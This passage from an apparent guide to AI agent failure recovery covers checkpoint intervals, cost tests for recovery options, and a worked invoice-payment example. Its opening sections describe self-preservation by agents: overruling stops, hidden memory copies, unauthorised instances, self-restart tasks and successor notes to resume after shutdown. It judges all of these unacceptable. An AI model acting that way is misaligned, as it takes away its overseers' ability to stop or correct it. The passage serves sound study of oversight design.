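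Another limitation is that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent could learn from other sources, it might disable the switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself.

These objections are good reasons for the company to choose carefully who may stop the agent, but they don't justify letting the agent decide whether a particular stop was a mistake. An overconfident agent would be the most likely to overrule a correct stop. The agent can tell the manager that a half-finished payment needs attention, but it should then stop. The stop record and the payment gateway work whether or not the agent thinks deferring is worthwhile.

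### Continuity measures that an agent starts itself

An agent with access to files and servers can preserve its own work. The techniques it uses to do this as part of its job may be the same ones that would keep it running against a principal's wishes.

| What the agent does | Is it acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the handover note that its instructions ask for | Yes | The company requested it and can read it |
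| Saves a checkpoint in the company's store before a risky step | Yes, if the harness logs it | A stop or deletion can reach it |
| Suggests adding a standby | Yes | A person decides |
| Copies its memory to an account the company doesn't know about | No | Nobody can stop, correct or erase a copy they don't know exists |
| Starts a second instance without permission | No | Shutting down the first instance leaves the second running |
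| Schedules a task to restart itself after a shutdown | No | It would override an ordered stop |

An undisclosed copy also violates other people's rights. If the invoice agent keeps a second memory store that the company doesn't know about, the company may tell Ana in good faith that it has erased her data while that store still holds her account number. A disclosed standby can satisfy Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement if the company's stop command also applies to the standby.

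An agent might make an undisclosed copy for a harmless reason, such as protecting a spreadsheet before editing it. The company usually can't tell from the copy why the agent made it, but it can respond without knowing the reason. It should preserve any evidence it needs, then either delete the copy or add it to the list of known copies, and remove the access that let the agent create it unnoticed. The harness should log new copies, instances and scheduled tasks automatically, because a log that relies on the agent's reports will miss anything the agent doesn't report.

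The invoice agent's suspicion about invoice 217 survived only because the agent wrote it down, so banning every measure that an agent starts itself would go too far. The company can instead give the agent specific places to save its work, and can test the stop command by checking what is still running afterwards.

Even a note saved in an approved place can undermine a manager's decision to stop an agent. A note such as "Payment 215 is unconfirmed, so check with the bank" helps whoever takes over. But if an agent writes "If the manager shuts you down, resume from this checkpoint", a reviewer should remove the note before another instance reads it, because it instructs its successor to disobey the manager.

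## When a recovery option is worth its cost

A company should compare costs only among the recovery options that its principals permit. That rules out keeping hidden copies of the agent's memory and restarting the agent after an order to stop it, whatever these would save.

The evidence on costs comes mostly from 2026 preprints whose authors deliberately interrupted agents in simulated tasks.

### The expected-cost test

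Over a period such as a month, an option is worth preparing if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its running cost plus the expected harm from recovering wrongly:

> N × p × L > C + U × q × H

- N is the number of failures the company expects that the option could help with.
- p is the chance that the option works when needed.
- L is the loss it then avoids, compared with the best response available without it.
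- C is the cost of keeping it ready, including storage, staff time and restore tests.
- U is the number of times the company expects to use it, including after false alarms.
- q is the chance that a use goes wrong, for example by paying a supplier twice.
- H is the average harm when that happens.

For example, a research agent might read papers overnight and write a summary. It does 100 runs a month at $2 each, and five of them crash, on average halfway through. Checkpoints would save about $1 per crash, or about $5 a month. Setting them up takes two hours of an engineer's time, which costs $10 a month when spread over a year.

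The invoice agent crashes twice a month, and one crash in ten interrupts a payment. Suppliers refund nine out of ten duplicate payments, and each duplicate takes $40 of staff time. The average payment is $1,600, so a duplicate costs $200 on average (10% of $1,600, plus $40). The table applies the test to these invented monthly figures.

| | Research agent: checkpoints | Invoice agent: effect log | Invoice agent: warm standby |
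|---|---|---|---|
| Failures it could help with (N) | 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance it works (p) | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Loss avoided each time (L) | $1 | $200 | $10 |
| Expected loss prevented | $4.50 | $38 | $19 |
| Running cost (C) | $10 | $20 | $60 |
| Expected harm from wrong recovery | about $0 | under $1 | $6 |
| Worth preparing? | No | Yes | No |

The research agent should start over from the beginning after a crash. If each run cost $50, though, checkpoints would prevent $112.50 of losses a month, well above their cost. The standby isn't worth its cost because suppliers can wait a day, so a faster takeover saves only the $10 of staff time needed to restart the agent by hand.

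Nobody knows N for rare disasters, but the company can work out how likely a disaster must be for the option to be worth its cost. If a backup costs $60 a year and rebuilding the memory store without it would cost $20,000, the backup is worthwhile once the chance of losing the store exceeds 0.3% a year. A small company might reasonably pay more than the test would justify, because a single $20,000 loss could do it more damage than many small ones.

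Mishra and Mishra apply a similar test to memory. They divide its added cost by the increase in success rate to find how much a completed task must be worth for memory to pay for itself. On their easiest customer-support tasks, agents with a fact store completed every task that depended on an earlier session, while agents without memory completed none. The store added about $0.0002 per session, so it pays for itself on these tasks if completing one is worth more than that.

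### How often to save a checkpoint

A company that uses checkpoints has to decide how often to save them. Frequent saves take more time but leave less work to repeat after a failure. Young proposed a rule for balancing the two in 1974, and Daly refined it in 2006 to include recovery time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013).

Let D be the time one save takes, T the working time between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saving adds D/T to the running time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys T/2 of work. Failures come once every M, so repeating that work adds T/(2M):

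> overhead = D/T + T/(2M)

The overhead is lowest where its rate of change with T is zero:

> −D/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2 × D × M)

At that interval, the two parts of the overhead are equal. If a save takes 30 seconds and failures come every 20 hours (72,000 seconds), T is √(2 × 30 × 72,000), or about 2,080 seconds (roughly 35 minutes).

| Time between saves | Time spent saving | Expected repeated work | Total overhead |
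|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0.04% | 50% |
| 35 minutes | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 8 hours | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |

The interval doesn't need to be exact. Halving or doubling it raises the overhead only from 2.9% to 3.6%, so an estimate of M that is wrong by a factor of four adds little overhead. This tolerance matters because M is hard to estimate for a particular system, as *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) points out. The same paper warns that the rule is valid only if M is much longer than D.

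The rule works well for the large computing jobs it was designed for. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applied it to a cluster of 504 chips training a language model, where failures came every 56.2 hours and a save took 18 to 32 seconds. In the first two phases of training, the engineers saved about a third as often as the rule recommends. When they shortened the interval between saves to 81.5 minutes, the overhead was 1.82%, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

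The agent systems Crab and DeltaBox make the calculation almost unnecessary. They save while the agent waits for the model, so D is close to zero and the harness can save after every step that changes something.

A related rule covers mistakes that only a check can find. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a harness that checks the work every k steps and returns to the last checkpoint if the check fails. If v is the cost of a check, measured in steps, and b is the chance of an error at each step, the best interval is approximately:

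> k = √(v / b)

If a check takes as much work as four steps and 1% of steps contain an error, the harness should check every 20 steps. The factor of 2 drops out of the formula because the harness discovers an error only at the next check, so it loses all the work since the previous check instead of half of it on average.

### Where agents break the rule's assumptions

The Young-Daly rule assumes that a checkpoint saves as much time as the work it protects originally took. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) tested this assumption on a coding agent. They interrupted the agent at the same step with and without a particular checkpoint, then compared recovery times. Their results come from the ten tasks where the recovered agent produced a correct fix.

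| Checkpoint | Work it protected | Time it saved |
|---|---|---|
| The first, compared with starting over | 156.5 seconds | 100.0 seconds |
| A second, one step later | 41.8 seconds | −1.1 seconds |

The second checkpoint saved no measurable time. A restored agent works out the rest of the task again, so a checkpoint that protects more work doesn't necessarily save more time. Akewar and Ranjan recommend saving one checkpoint at the first safe point and adding others only if the job has more than one step that takes a lot of work. Their tasks had only three or four steps, with 74% of the work in the first, so the advice may not suit an agent that processes 30 invoices.

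The rule also treats every minute of work as equally valuable. If the invoice agent loses an hour of matching invoices to orders, it can repeat the work for a few cents. But if it loses the reason it suspected fraud on invoice 217, the company could lose the whole payment. So the harness should save after a valuable finding or a human decision, even if it last saved a minute ago.

Failures also tend to cluster. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a research project that used hundreds of agent runs. One evening, an account reached its spending limit and 29 runs failed together, 12 partway through and 17 within seconds of starting. An average time between failures would not have predicted this, and restarting the agents before someone raised the limit would only have caused more failures.

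The agent needs to record external effects in the effect log immediately, whatever checkpoint interval the rule gives, because a checkpoint that is 35 minutes old could miss a dozen payments.

### Five responses to a failure

After a failure, the harness or a person has to choose what to do with the saved state.

| Response | When it is the best choice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the failed call | The fault is temporary and repeating the call is safe | The call fails again or repeats an external effect |
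| Resume from the latest state | Much of the work is done, and the plan and records are sound | The agent carries an unnoticed error forward |
| Restore an older state | A mistake has a known starting point, and the work before it is good | Old facts and permissions return |
| Start afresh from notes | Little work is done, or the plan or conversation is unreliable | The notes leave out something important |
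| Hand over to a person | The stakes are high, the evidence is unclear or other responses have failed | The work waits, and the person may misjudge it |

A retry suits a problem that clears after a short wait, such as a rate limit, but it's unlikely to help when the request itself is the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 had crashed because the provider's content filter rejected a request. Sending the same text again would probably have produced the same rejection. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written, so a company should check that an answer came from the agent.

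### Resuming or starting again

An agent that resumes after a failure keeps its finished work but may be less likely to succeed than one that starts over. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, compared the two options on 30 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. They interrupted each run with one temporary failure, either near the start or about 70% of the way through. They then divided the total energy used, including that of failed runs, by the number of runs that finished correctly.

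After early failures, agents that restarted finished 112 of 120 runs correctly, compared with 91 of 120 for agents that resumed. Restarting also used 22% less energy per success. After late failures, restarting meant repeating most of the task, and resuming used 24% less energy.

Their condition for choosing between the two also works for money. A restart is cheaper if:

> S < (r − 1) × E + r × X

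S is the amount already spent, E is the cost of a complete run, and X is the cost that resuming adds to that of the remaining work. The ratio r is the success rate after restarting divided by the success rate after resuming. Suppose a complete run costs $10 and resuming adds $1. With the success rates from the early failures, r is 93% divided by 76%, or 1.23, so restarting is cheaper if the agent has spent less than about $3.50. If both options succeed equally often, restarting is cheaper only if the agent has spent less than the $1 that resuming adds.

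A third option was to return to the start of the interrupted turn (the work on a single user request). This never repeats more than one turn, and it was the best choice for a harness that responds to every failure in the same way. On average, it used 6.5% more energy per success than the option that used the least for each kind of failure, compared with 15.2% more for always resuming and 18.7% more for always restarting.

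Judging by success rates, restarting was also the better choice after early failures on three other models, although for one of them resuming still used less energy after tool failures. The tests used a single machine, tasks the models could already do reliably, and tools whose state could be reset. The measure also counts only the energy a failed run wastes, so a company should give the success rate more weight than this condition does if a failed run could pay the wrong supplier.

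### When the agent caused the failure

The failures in that study came from outside the agent. If the agent's own plan was wrong, resuming only continues that plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, the agent responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent chose a different next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

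In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents can repair an earlier mistake. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They then restored the state just after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there. The models received either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of the mistake, or a repair plan.

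The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all models, the correction rate was about 2% whether they received no help, a notice that there was a mistake, or the mistake's location. It rose to 11% with a plan. Some mistakes were impossible to fix. For mistakes with a known fix in the two benchmarks that every model attempted, the best model recovered 54% of the time with a plan.

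Recovery takes many more model calls with weaker models because of their failed attempts. On the same fixable mistakes, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls for each complete recovery, counting failed attempts, while Llama-3.3-70B needed 415. Finishing the task is also poor evidence that the agent repaired its mistake. In a third benchmark, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Telling the invoice agent "something went wrong earlier" and letting it carry on is therefore a weak response. Someone needs to find the error, write down how to fix it, and then check the result in the bank's records.

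If the false belief is in the conversation, starting a new session from notes removes it, unless the notes repeat it. The notes should contain the goal, the checked facts and the evidence of what failed, but not the old plan. If the false belief is in the memory store, a new session will read it, so the company has to repair the store first.

The results for fresh starts are mixed. On the 82 engineering tasks in Zhuang and colleagues' main test, restarting with notes did better than continuing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it did worse, completing 70.8% of tasks compared with 78.7% for continuing and 83.1% for rewinding. The seven-task gap between restarting and continuing could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to restart by default after every failure.

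A fresh start can also keep finished work. After the spending limit stopped the 29 runs, an attempt to resume them in place began rerunning agents that had already finished. The project stopped that attempt within two minutes, then launched new runs for only the unfinished items and told each agent to read and complete its predecessor's partial file.

### When to involve a person

Having a person make a decision costs more than a retry, so the company has to choose which decisions need a person. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) modelled this choice for a 16-step image-editing task. When the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right, the best schedule had the user confirm nearly every step. At 99%, the user confirmed only once, at the end. The model balances the user's time against repeated work, so it doesn't justify leaving payment approval until the end.

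Repeated failure is another reason to hand a task over to a person. If the invoice agent crashes twice on the same invoice, the harness can set that invoice aside and let the agent continue with the others.

### What the measurements leave out

Akewar and Ranjan measured some of the quantities in the expected-cost test. Saving a coding agent's files and conversation took 4.4 seconds on average, and restoring them took 9.7 seconds. Recovery took an average of 226.5 seconds and 640,651 tokens when the agent started over, but 108.6 seconds and 162,656 tokens when it restored a checkpoint saved after the first step. These averages cover different mixtures of tasks and failure points, so they are less reliable than the paired comparison.

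Failure rates are much less certain. Panigrahy and colleagues cite a figure from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, that about one in twenty model requests failed in February 2026. That figure doesn't measure how often agents fail, because software often retries a failed request automatically before the failure reaches the agent. None of the studies in this section measures the mean time between failures for agents in everyday use, or how often a recovery harms a real business. A company has to estimate M from its own crash records, and q from restore tests and past mistakes.

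Any estimate of a recovery option's value also has to allow for the chance that the recovery software doesn't work. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, reports that the resume function in Anthropic's software library was unreliable during its experiments. ResearchGym's own agent saved the whole conversation after every turn and reloaded it after an interruption. The test harness also counted money spent in crashed runs toward the agent's budget, so resuming didn't reset it.

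### One payment in doubt

Suppose the invoice agent is working through invoices 231 to 260 when its server crashes at 10:40. The latest checkpoint is from 10:15. The effect log shows that the agent paid invoices 252 to 254 after that, and it lists invoice 255, for $1,200, as "started". The bank doesn't accept idempotency keys. Its records show no payment for 255, but new payments can take up to two hours to appear. The invoice is due in eight days.

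There is no stop record, and the payment gateway confirms that the agent still has permission to work. The agent should resume from the checkpoint instead of starting again, because most of the batch is finished and nothing suggests that the plan or the memory store is faulty. The harness copies the three completed payments from the log into the agent's conversation.

Invoice 255 needs a separate decision. A duplicate payment would cost $160 on average (10% of $1,200, plus $40 of staff time). Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first payment went through, falling to 1% if it still hasn't appeared after two hours.

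| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay again now | 30% × $160 = $48 |
| Have someone phone the bank now | $10 of staff time |
| Wait two hours, search again and pay only if nothing appears | At most 1% × $160 = $1.60 |

Waiting does the least harm because the supplier doesn't need the money today. The harness puts invoice 255 on hold until 12:45 and counts the $1,200 against the monthly limit in the meantime. The agent moves on to invoice 256. If the second search finds the payment, the harness marks invoice 255 as paid. If not, the gateway checks that the manager's approval is still valid before it sends the money.

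If a $100 late fee applied from 11:00, the phone call would be the best choice. For a $20,000 payment, a 1% chance of a duplicate would have an expected cost of $20.40, so someone should phone the bank before the agent pays, even after the two-hour wait. The company should set the threshold for phoning in advance and put it in the payment gateway, so that a restored agent doesn't have to estimate these probabilities.
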